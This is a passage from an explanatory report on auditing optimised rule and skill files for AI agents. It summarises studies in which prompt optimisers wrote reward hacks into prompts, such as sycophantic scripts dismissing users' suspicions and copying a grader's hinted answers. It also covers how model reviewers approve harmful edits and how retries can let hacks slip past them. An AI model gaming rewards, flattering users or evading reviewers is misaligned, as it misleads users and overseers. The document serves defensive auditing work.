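SkillOpt's spreadsheet rule fails this test in its longer version and passes it in the printed one. The longer version ties fixed values to how the grader reads cells, which reveals the strategy. The printed version has no such condition and looks like ordinary software advice. A reader's chance of spotting a strategy therefore depends on how much of the reason for it the optimiser happened to write down.

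A readable hack can also help a developer repair the scorer. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a developer who saw a prompt telling the model to follow hints would know to remove accidental hints from the training data. In the word-chain tasks, the developer could hide the model's commentary from the grader. Harmless rules can also reveal what the reward favours. The sycophancy prompts often told the model to recommend mental health professionals to sceptical users, because the reward for those users included a point for suggesting that they talk to a human.

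### Shortening and sanitising

Much of the sycophancy prompt has nothing to do with trust. It bans section headings, calls for heavy bold type, prescribes a greeting and lists suitable jargon. A reader has to read through these instructions to find the two scripts, and might miss the scripts among them if the prompt were less blatant.

Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed an automatic method that shortens prompts by removing the parts that don't contribute to reward. In their example, the shortened prompt keeps the memory search, the signs of each kind of user, and the two sets of replies, but drops the formatting rules and the sample conversations. Because the method keeps whatever earns reward, it preserves the hack and makes it easier to see.

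To sanitise an optimised prompt, a language model reads it and deletes the instructions that describe reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll found that this generally lowered the reward that GEPA had optimised, raised the "true" reward for what they wanted, and reduced hacking. This suggests that the prompts also contained some useful advice, and that a developer can keep that advice while removing the hack.

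When they sanitise the shortened sycophancy prompt, only two guidelines remain. The model should reply that there is no scientific evidence, citing psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and should give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. (This combination is an illustration. In the experiments, they didn't shorten and sanitise the same prompt.)

The remaining guidelines are much better than the original but still not safe to deploy. They tell the model to dismiss whatever the user suspects. That works in these tasks, where every user asks about a false or speculative idea. But a tenant who has found a hidden camera, or an employee whose company really does track their laptop, would get the same reply and perhaps a suggestion to see a therapist. The true reward wouldn't expose this fault if its tasks never include a user who is right. After sanitising a file, an auditor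 should reread what is left as if it were new and test it on cases where its advice would be wrong.

Shortening has a similar weakness, because it keeps or deletes each sentence according to its effect on the reward. Suppose a customer-service file forbids the agent to read out a customer's home address, but the scorer never checks for this. Deleting the rule wouldn't lower the reward, so the method could remove it. The short version is a useful reading aid, but the auditor should base approval on the full file, unless the developer plans to deploy the short one and tests it separately.

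### When the description goes but the hack stays

In a few cases, Biddulph and Carroll found that their sanitising model had deleted the main description of a hack but left phrases that still caused some hacking. The rate was lower than with the full prompt but not zero. They give three examples:

- Sample replies can demonstrate the hack without explaining it.
- In some of the multiple-choice tasks, the hint takes the form of a fake Python script that seems to grade the answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
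- In the sycophancy tasks, an instruction to use jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

These leftovers weaken the argument that if a rule file is in plain English, a reader will see the strategy in it. An auditor can read every word and still miss the strategy, because it depends on how this particular model reacts to the words rather than on what they mean, and the auditor can't learn that from the file.

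Biddulph and Carroll think this may not be a serious problem, because a person could notice the odd phrases and consider whether they are hacks. That seems right for the grading script, since a model taking an exam has no obvious need to know about one. It is less convincing for the jargon, because the same line in the full prompt describes the tone as serious, empathetic and professional, and a reader could easily read the list as a matter of style.

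The jargon list also shows a problem with shortening, the same one that duplicate rules cause. The list is in the full sycophancy prompt but not in the shortened version, so it evidently added little or no reward while the prompt contained the two scripts. Once someone deletes the scripts, though, the same kind of instruction can bring back part of the hack.

Shortening could also make a prompt harder to audit. If an obscure phrase and a plain description each produce the full hack, an automatic shortener might delete the description and keep the phrase, since either one is enough. Biddulph and Carroll don't report this happening. An auditor can guard against it by reading the full file before the short one and measuring the rate of hacking again after every deletion.

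Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by reversing GEPA's reward, so that it searched for prompts that made a model do worse. The prompts had to keep all the information needed for the task and couldn't contradict it, but the optimiser could add extras such as trivia. The optimiser developed one prompt on competition mathematics problems from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers tested it with GPT-5 Mini on 30 problems from 2025, five times each.

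The resulting prompt contains the normal instructions, including the format for the final answer, interspersed with statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With the clean prompt, the model got 114 of 150 attempts right (76%). With the trivia, it got 15 right (10%) and usually ended its response with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer.

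A reader would find the trivia strange but would hardly predict that it would wipe out most of the correct answers. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the collapse to an interaction between the extra facts and the strict format, so neither part would look dangerous alone. This was a deliberate search for harm, and an ordinary optimiser that rewards good answers would reject such a prompt. But an ordinary optimiser rejects only the harm its scorer measures. The practical lesson is to delete, and then test without, any sentence whose purpose nobody can explain, even if it looks harmless. (Some optimisers can produce prompts that nobody can read at all, and reading offers no protection against those.)

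### Habits and strategies that never reach the page

Reading the instructions can also miss unwanted behaviour that the model shows without them. In an early version of the word-chain tasks, the user's message asked the model to explain how strong each phrase was "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. Because the model already behaved as the flawed reward favoured, the optimiser did not need to add an instruction. To study whether the optimiser would teach the hack, Biddulph and Carroll had to change the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

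This is consistent with the claim that whatever the agent learned is in the file, because the agent hadn't learned the habit from the optimiser. But an auditor also needs to know about habits the model already had. A clean file is evidence that the optimiser didn't have to write down a bad strategy, possibly because the model already had it. An auditor can check for this by running the model on the same tasks without the file and looking for the hack.

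Reading the finished file also doesn't reveal deleted rules, such as the tax rules that Wahi's optimiser removed.

Biddulph and Carroll also report that in two of the three sets of tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. They suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. This matters little to someone auditing a finished rule file, since a strategy that the optimiser never found can't be in use. It matters more to a developer who optimises a prompt to learn what reinforcement learning would teach a model on the same tasks. A clean prompt might then mean only that the optimiser couldn't find or express the hack that weight training would have found. The result therefore weakens the plain-English step when people apply it to strategies beyond those already in the file.

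Showing GEPA examples of responses from a model that had already learned the tasks through reinforcement learning partly closed the gap. The examples improved the prompts even when they left out the model's reasoning. A developer could use this method to get a readable account of some of what a trained model has learned. The account would be incomplete wherever the prompt still gets less reward than the model it imitates.

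### How often model reviewers get it wrong

Somebody has to recognise a bad strategy even when a file states it plainly. Companies that optimise many files will be tempted to give that job to another language model, as Wahi did with the Teacher, which reviewed each proposed edit.

Wahi's safeguards blocked or reversed thirteen changes. Simple mechanical checks stopped five before the Teacher saw them. Three of these told the agent to read files or run commands, and two had too many examples. Six others were the harmful edits the Teacher had approved, and the system reversed them only after they lowered the measured score. Wahi says the Teacher approved them because it "grades text, not outcomes".

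The thirteen changes include only those that were stopped, so six out of thirteen isn't the Teacher's error rate. Wahi's systems ran about fifty rounds of optimisation. If each round applied roughly one approved edit, about one approval in eight was a mistake. This rough estimate covers only mistakes that lowered the score. If the Teacher approved an edit that raised the score by exploiting the scorer, it would appear in these records as a success.

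The loop's design made the Teacher's job harder. Wahi points out that the Teacher reads text written to persuade it. When it rejects an edit, the optimiser receives the Teacher's objections and can try again, up to three attempts in all, so later drafts may satisfy the Teacher without being better.

Suppose a reviewer catches a bad edit 70% of the time, and the optimiser submits three drafts with the same underlying fault. If the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one draft gets through is

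1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The 70% figure is invented, and in practice some rewrites will remove the fault. But retries can clearly turn a fairly good reviewer into a poor one. They may also train the optimiser to describe a hack in more acceptable-sounding terms, which would undo the main benefit of having it in writing. A final reviewer whose comments never go back to the optimiser avoids this problem, but discards some edits that a second draft could have fixed. Corrupted feedback, whether from a bug or an attacker, can also lead an optimiser to make harmful edits that look like routine improvements.

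A reviewer can notice the dangerous part of a text and still misjudge it. Wahi had a language model rate software from 1 to 5. One library contained real passwords in its code and silently discarded every error. The model gave it 4 and praised the error handling as "defensive". It also gave a robustness score of 4 to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, while a human expert gave it 1. These examples involve code, but a rule can be just as easy to misread. A reviewer could mistake "Continue without interrupting the user when a check fails" for good customer service.

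More detailed instructions didn't help the reviewing model. Over four revisions of the scoring guide, its exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the starting 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% when Wahi made the model write its reasons before its score instead of afterwards. That change is easy and probably worth making, though the improvement over the starting version was only three software packages out of 54, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

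Huang and colleagues found that a reviewer did even worse at judging which rules would be useful. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same agent and type of task, and asked which would perform better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is about chance. When the two skills' results differed by at least five points, its accuracy was only 15.8%, far below chance.

In Huang and colleagues' example, the better skill listed specific failures and how to handle each, such as calculating values in advance when the software won't evaluate formulas. The worse skill gave general advice, such as resolving the "contract" before writing code. General advice is hard to disagree with, which may be why it appealed to the reviewer.

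This looks inconsistent with the 86% agreement that Piao and colleagues got when a model compared finished skills. One difference is that their judge had explicit criteria, while Huang and colleagues gave theirs none. That suggests asking reviewers specific questions about each rule instead of whether a file looks good. Both studies measured usefulness, though, and a very useful rule can also be a hack. The advice about calculating values in advance is close to the SkillOpt rule that suits the grader better than some users.

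### Human reviewers

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for a human reader, so their result doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes. Some studies have tested people directly, mostly on how well they can predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote system prompts and predicted from them how strongly a chatbot would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated positively with the measured levels for all fifteen traits the researchers could analyse, so the text was informative. But people overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. The study measured traits from activity inside the model, which may not match what a user would notice in its replies. An outside auditor may also be less hopeful than participants who had written the prompts, but a company auditing its own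 file would be in much the same position as they were.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found large errors in a similar task. People who had only the system prompt were off by about 0.6 to 0.7 when predicting the chatbot's behaviour scores, while a single message in the study's simulations changed those scores by about 0.25 on average. The errors grew after people read the chatbot's replies. Auditors who read a few trajectories after reading the rules shouldn't assume that this has corrected their first impression.

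Reading can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. For follow-up questions that reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% before the explanations and 40% after. The study used explanations rather than rule files, but an auditor's sense of understanding a file is still poor evidence that the audit worked.

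These studies asked people to predict behaviour, which is harder than spotting an openly bad rule. Almost any adult would object to the sycophancy prompt, even if they couldn't predict the chatbot's empathy score. The results are more relevant to leftovers such as the jargon list, where a reader has to predict how the model will respond to notice the problem.

An auditor can measure how well reviewers detect bad rules by planting some in copies of a file and asking the reviewers to find them. Some planted rules should state a hack openly, and others should convey it indirectly through a sample reply, a suggestive word list or a condition that depends on the grader. The reviewers also need clean copies so that the auditor can measure false alarms, because someone who flags every rule will find all the planted ones without being able to tell good rules from bad.

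Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If a reviewer finds all of k planted rules, the highest miss rate m that is still consistent with that result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − m)ᵏ = 0.05.

With 20 planted rules, m is about 14%, so the reviewer could still miss one bad rule in seven. The estimate also applies only to rules like the planted ones, and rules that a person invents may be easier to spot than those an optimiser finds. To get more realistic examples, the auditor can run the optimiser against a deliberately flawed scorer, as Biddulph and Carroll did, and plant the resulting rules.

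## What the text leaves out, and when to audit again

Even a reviewer who catches every bad rule has read only one of the four things that determine what the agent does. Yang and colleagues write an attempt at a task as

(trajectory, score) = h(M, x, s),

where h is the harness, M the frozen model, x the task and s the rule file. Reading covers only s. The other three can change while the file stays the same, so the file describes a change to an agent and not the agent itself.

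In their own comparisons, the researchers used one hand-written file per benchmark and kept it the same when the model or harness changed.

| Hand-written file for | Model and harness | Score, no file | Score with file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.5, direct chat | 83.6 | 91.8 | +8.2 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini, direct chat | 73.1 | 56.7 | −16.4 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.5, direct chat | 33.1 | 66.9 | +33.8 |
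| OfficeQA | GPT-5.5, Codex | 38.3 | 40.0 | +1.7 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 57.6 | 66.3 | +8.7 |

With the ALFWorld file, GPT-5.5 completed 11 more of the 134 tasks and GPT-5.4-mini completed 22 fewer. The file lowered the scores of all six other models tested, though GPT-5.4 completed only one fewer task. The web-development study also found little overlap in which skills helped different models.

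The OfficeQA file doubled GPT-5.5's score in direct chat but barely helped the same model in Codex. Claude Code had less to gain from the file because it did well without it, but a high starting score can't explain the Codex result. The difference may be partly due to where the rules are placed. In direct chat they come at the start of the system prompt, while the Codex harness puts them in a separate file beside the task files.

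### One rule in four agents

An invented example shows how the parts combine. A rule file for spreadsheet work contains the sentence "Reopen the saved workbook and fill any result cells that are still blank." A user asks for formulas, and the agent writes them. One harness offers only a Python library that saves formulas without calculating them, so the cells look blank when the agent reads their values. A second harness recalculates every workbook when the agent saves it. The agent can run on either of two models, only one of which has learned that the library doesn't calculate formulas.

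| | Library only | Workbook recalculated on saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the limitation | Sees blanks, recognises the cause, keeps the formulas | Sees values, keeps the formulas |
| Model that doesn't | Sees blanks, replaces the formulas with fixed numbers | Sees values, keeps the formulas |

Three of these agents do what the user wanted, but the fourth obeys the rule and destroys the formulas. Suppose the auditor approved the file for the model that knows the limitation, running in the harness that recalculates. Changing only the model or only the harness would do no harm. Changing both causes the failure, so an auditor who tests each change separately will miss it.

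In one case Wahi ran into, a prompt emphatically told the agent to read a reference file before proceeding, which is sensible advice for an agent that can open files. Wahi then ran the agents without tools to stop them copying saved answers, and in four test cases the agent kept trying to open the file until it ran out of time. Someone reading the prompt would have had no reason to object to the instruction.

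Another of Wahi's mishaps came from a mismatch between the optimiser's written instructions and the harness. The instructions allowed the optimiser to add up to three examples at a time, but a program rejected any edit with more than one, so two proposals failed. This only led to a retry, but it shows that anyone who moves a rule into code also has to keep the text and the code consistent.

### Inputs and conflicts that the rules don't settle

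When a request matches no rule, the agent falls back on the model's default behaviour, which the file doesn't describe. An auditor can measure how often this happens by sampling real requests and marking which rules apply to each. If 30 requests out of 100 match no specific rule, even an auditor who understands the file perfectly will learn very little from it about how the agent will handle those 30. The share will change as people find new uses for the agent.

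When two rules conflict, a reader can usually see the conflict but can't tell which rule the model will follow. Wahi first tried to repair the prompt about the reference file by adding a plainly worded exception at the end of the section, telling the agent not to call file tools when it had none. This fixed two of the four cases, but in the other two the agent still followed the earlier instruction to read the file. Wahi then put the exception at the top of the section and stated that it overrode the other instructions, and all four cases passed.

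Wahi concludes that a rule's position can matter about as much as its content. But the second version was also far more forceful, so four cases can't separate the effect of position from that of emphasis. An auditor can separate them by swapping the order of two conflicting rules without rewording them, then running the agent on tasks where both apply.

The order of rules is worth checking in optimised files because SkillOpt can edit a file by appending text, which can leave a correction below the rule it corrects. The model given Wahi's prompt didn't reliably treat later text as overriding earlier text.

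### Effects of wording apart from its meaning

A rule's wording can also affect the model in ways unrelated to the rule's meaning. Some of the early evidence came from continuous prompts, lists of numbers that stand in for words in a model's input and that training adjusts directly. Researchers read such a prompt by replacing each group of numbers with the nearest word. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that the resulting words often seem irrelevant to the task. It also hypothesises that, for any given text, some continuous prompt translates into that text and does the task nearly as well as the best continuous prompt, even if the text contradicts the task.

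Rule files avoid this particular problem because the model receives the words themselves, with no translation. But ordinary tokens can be misleading too. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that would make a model respond as it did to a normal prompt. The strings they found were unintelligible to people, produced similar behaviour, and also worked on other models. A later paper, *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), cites evidence that the machine-made prompts that transfer best contain a larger share of English words, so the most portable ones may be somewhat less alien than they look.

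By 2025, researchers were treating such text as partly understandable to models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced the background passages for questions with versions too garbled for people to follow. Models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one test set and 61.6% on another. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deleted words from prompts made of worked examples and found that the unnatural text that remained could work better than the original.

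In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. They had a model write 24 candidates based on personas, rituals or style, and filtered out any that used vocabulary from the task. They kept the best five, generated variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the resulting prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts from a task-aware optimiser. On a set of hard science questions, prompts that were mostly gibberish did as well as the readable irrelevant ones.

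These results probably overstate how much the irrelevant text did. The prompts also told the model to answer the question directly, and the gibberish kept enough English to specify the answer format. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with standard prompts and 92% with an irrelevant one. A model that strong should solve nearly all of them, so the standard prompts may have lowered its score by changing the form or length of its answers. A reader could have found the part of the irrelevant prompt that fixed this.

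The steering experiments are harder to explain away. Given prompts built around the idea of being first, the same model chose option A on over 98% of questions in three benchmarks, more often than when it was told directly to pick the first answer. But the effect had clear limits. With gibberish prompts, the model chose A on only 57% of the science questions. With irrelevant prompts, it gave prime numbers in just 15% of its answers to mathematics problems, compared with 66% when it was told directly to do so.

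The most worrying evidence for an auditor involves text that looks normal. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an unrelated six-sentence story about a walk, then asked whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The probability that the model answered yes was 6.0% with the original story and 99.93% after they replaced each sentence with a carefully chosen paraphrase.

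To find such texts, they make a template with several slots and a list of interchangeable phrases for each. For most of the open models, they measured the response to 12,000 random combinations and then estimated the effect of each phrase. The effects roughly add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

log-odds of yes ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L).

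Here sᵢ is the phrase in slot i, and βᵢ(sᵢ) is its estimated effect. Across models and settings, this sum typically explained about three quarters of the variation between random prompts. Combining phrases whose effects are in the same direction gives an extreme prompt.

The story shows why such an effect is hard to find one sentence at a time. The odds of yes rose from about 0.064 to about 1,430, or by a factor of 22,000. If the six sentences contributed equally, each multiplied the odds by

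22,000^(1/6) ≈ 5.3.

Changing one paraphrase back would divide the odds of yes by 5.3 but still leave the probability at 99.6%, so an auditor who tested each sentence separately would conclude that none mattered.

Recent commercial models are also susceptible. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was conscious in 0% of test runs after one list of ten animals and in 100% after another. Typing errors in an irrelevant story changed how often GPT-5.6 Terra said yes to the moral question, from 31% to 87%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose two-answer questions on which these models were undecided. They didn't test whether an agent would take a different action or break an explicit rule. The finding is therefore most relevant where a file leaves a decision open, such as whether to stop and ask the user about an unclear request.

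An optimiser like SkillOpt scores a few dozen candidates at most, so it is unlikely to produce a strong hidden effect by accident, but it could easily introduce smaller ones. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the gap between the two extreme prompts averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. If that gap were ten units of log-odds, a typical random choice of wording would shift the answer by about one unit, enough to turn an even chance into 73%.

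An auditor can estimate the size of this effect by comparing the agent's behaviour under several careful paraphrases of the whole file. If the behaviour varies a lot, the approval should cover only the exact text that the auditor tested. However, paraphrasing isn't a reliable way to clean a suspicious file, because the relative effects of the phrases can persist when the surrounding text changes.

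Changing the model isn't reliable either. Prompts that Batorski and colleagues found for one model mostly failed on others, but Boix-Adsera and Tessler's lists of animals tended to push different models in the same direction.

### Running the cheap checks first

Reading leaves so much open that an auditor also has to run the agent, which takes far more compute than any other part of the work. Wahi recorded all the tokens used in one optimisation run on the suite of 100 contract cases. The models that diagnosed the failures, drafted an edit and reviewed it used about 15,000 tokens in total. Running the suite used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. This ratio comes from a single run, but the order of the checks would be the same even if it were off by a factor of ten.

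| Check | Approximate cost | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| String searches, counts and a comparison with the last approved version | Almost nothing | What has changed, and whether the text contains copied passages, stray names or commands to use tools |
| One model's review of an edit | 10,000 tokens | Which rules look narrow, contradictory or impossible to carry out |
| Full run of the test suite | 10 million tokens | How the agent scores with this file, model and harness |

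In Wahi's system, a failed string check overrides a model's approval, and an edit that passes both must still pass the full run. It makes sense for the auditor to read after the string checks, when the comparison has identified the sentences that changed.

The results of the full ten-million-token run are only as reliable as the scorer, so the auditor should first test the scorer on a few deliberately bad files.

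Between the review and the full run, the auditor can rerun only the tasks that match a changed rule's trigger. Ten contract cases would cost about a tenth as much as the full suite. This detects a rule that fails on the tasks it is meant for, but not one that disrupts other tasks, so a file still needs a full run before it goes into use.

These checks will usually find nothing, so an auditor could easily start to skip them. None of Wahi's safeguards fired during the 100-case run, but on other runs they caught the harmful edits that the Teacher had approved.

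### What to keep on record

A later auditor should be able to reconstruct what the first one approved and why. That takes at least these records:

- **The edit history.** SkillOpt writes a report at each step that lists which edits it applied and which it skipped. "Applied" means only that the edit entered the candidate file, so the record also needs the candidate's score.
- **The evidence for each rule.** If someone deletes a recorded event, the service that Chalef and colleagues describe withdraws every skill that cites it and schedules a repair. The citations also let an auditor see whether a rule came from text that an outsider could have written, such as a customer's message or a web page.
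- **The rejected edits, with reasons.** SkillOpt's own buffer lasts only one epoch, so someone has to save a copy. Chalef and colleagues keep each proposal's fate, distinguishing rejection by a scanner, a reviewing model, a person or a failed evaluation. Without this history, an optimiser or a well-meaning employee may reintroduce an edit that has already failed.
- **The exact file.** Chalef and colleagues never overwrite a version, and restoring an old one creates a new entry. In their experiments they also stored a digital fingerprint of the skills, a short code that changes if even one character does. Given what typing errors can do, this is worth the trivial effort.
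- **The model, harness and scorer.** The record should name their versions and list the tools, permissions, step limits and other instructions in the agent's context. Chalef and colleagues' service asks for the evaluator's version and the environment with every evaluation result.

A commercial model may behave differently under the same version name, because providers can change how they serve it between runs. For this reason, Chalef and colleagues ran agents with and without skills at the same time. An auditor can check for such changes by keeping a small set of reference tasks and their trajectories, and repeating the tasks at intervals.

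### When to audit again

An approval applies to a specific combination of file, model, harness and kind of task, so changing any of them can make it out of date. The table lists suggested starting points for a new audit after the most common changes.

| Event | What may have changed | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the file, even to fix spelling or reorder rules | Effects of wording; which of two conflicting rules wins | Compare the versions, then run the reference tasks |
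| The company changes the model, or the provider updates it | How the agent interprets every rule | Run the suite with and without the file |
| The agent gains or loses a tool, a permission or a memory store | Rules that assume the old set-up | Look for rules the agent can no longer carry out, then run tasks that trigger them |
| The harness loads another rule file alongside this one | Conflicts between the files | List pairs of rules that can apply together, and test those pairs |
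| People use the agent for a new kind of work | The share of requests that no rule covers | Repeat the prediction test on the new tasks |
| Someone finds a fault in the scorer or the labels | The reason for keeping or deleting any rule since the fault began | Rescore those edits, including the deletions |
| A law or professional standard changes | Rules that took their limits from it | Update the rules and rerun the tasks they affect |

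Several changes often happen at once, for instance when a company moves to a new model and adopts its developer's harness. The auditor should then test the final combination, because testing each change separately can miss a failure like the one in the spreadsheet example.

A fall in the agent's success rate is also a reason to audit again, but it is hard to judge from a small number of uses. Chalef and colleagues rate each skill by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate (the Wilson interval), counting only outcomes that someone or something other than the agent has verified. Nine successes in ten uses give a rating of about 60%, while 90 in 100 give about 83%. An auditor can set an alarm for when this rating drops below an agreed level, and should restart the count when the model or harness changes, since the old successes came from a different agent.

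The rating can't show why a skill is failing. The tasks may have become harder, in which case removing the file could make performance worse. Chalef and colleagues point out that only a controlled evaluation can estimate a skill's causal effect.

### Compressing an approved file

People may be tempted to treat compression as a harmless edit, and they have a strong incentive to compress because optimised files keep growing. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that five rounds of optimisation lengthened skills to about five times their original size on average. Much of the growth was repetition. A ban on overwriting the source file might appear in the introduction, three branches of the procedure and an example.

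SkillZip shortens a file without running any tasks. A language model first extracts the file's requirements, including when to use the skill, the order of the steps, the arguments each tool needs, the rules with their conditions, and the required output. Each requirement has to cite the passage it came from. A program then merges repeated rules, moves a rule to a common heading if it applies to everything beneath it, and replaces repeated sequences of steps with one shared procedure. It may choose the shortest version only among those that satisfy

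for every extracted requirement a: the compressed file covers a.

SkillZip copies a passage word for word if the extracting model can't interpret it confidently. As an optional last check, SkillZip extracts the requirements again from the shortened file, compares them with the originals and restores the source text for any that are missing.

SkillZip keeps a ban that rarely applies because it is one of the file's requirements. Biddulph and Carroll's reward-based shortening can lose rules that matter only in rare cases.

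The compressed files were 31.2% shorter on average. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the average score was 57.7% with the compressed files and 57.0% with the originals. Five scores rose and four fell, with the largest drop at 2.5 points. These results are good evidence that compression did no serious damage on these benchmarks, but they wouldn't reveal a change in rare behaviour.

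Bai and colleagues say that a structural check can't prove the agent will behave the same way with the shortened file as with the original. The guarantee covers only the requirements that the model extracted. If the model misreads a condition in both files, the final comparison will find no difference. Compression also rewords sentences, moves them and removes repetition. An agent may follow a ban less reliably when it appears once than when it appears five times, even though a person would consider the two files equivalent.

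An auditor can still use the list of requirements by comparing it with the original by hand, concentrating on conditions, exceptions and prohibitions. SkillZip can also run continuously during optimisation, sorting each new edit by whether it repeats an existing requirement, refines one, adds a new one or makes it worthwhile to reorganise the text. An auditor can then read the refinements and additions first. Before approving the shortened file, though, the auditor should run both versions on the same tasks, including some that trigger the rarest rules and some where the agent would be tempted to break a ban that now appears only once.
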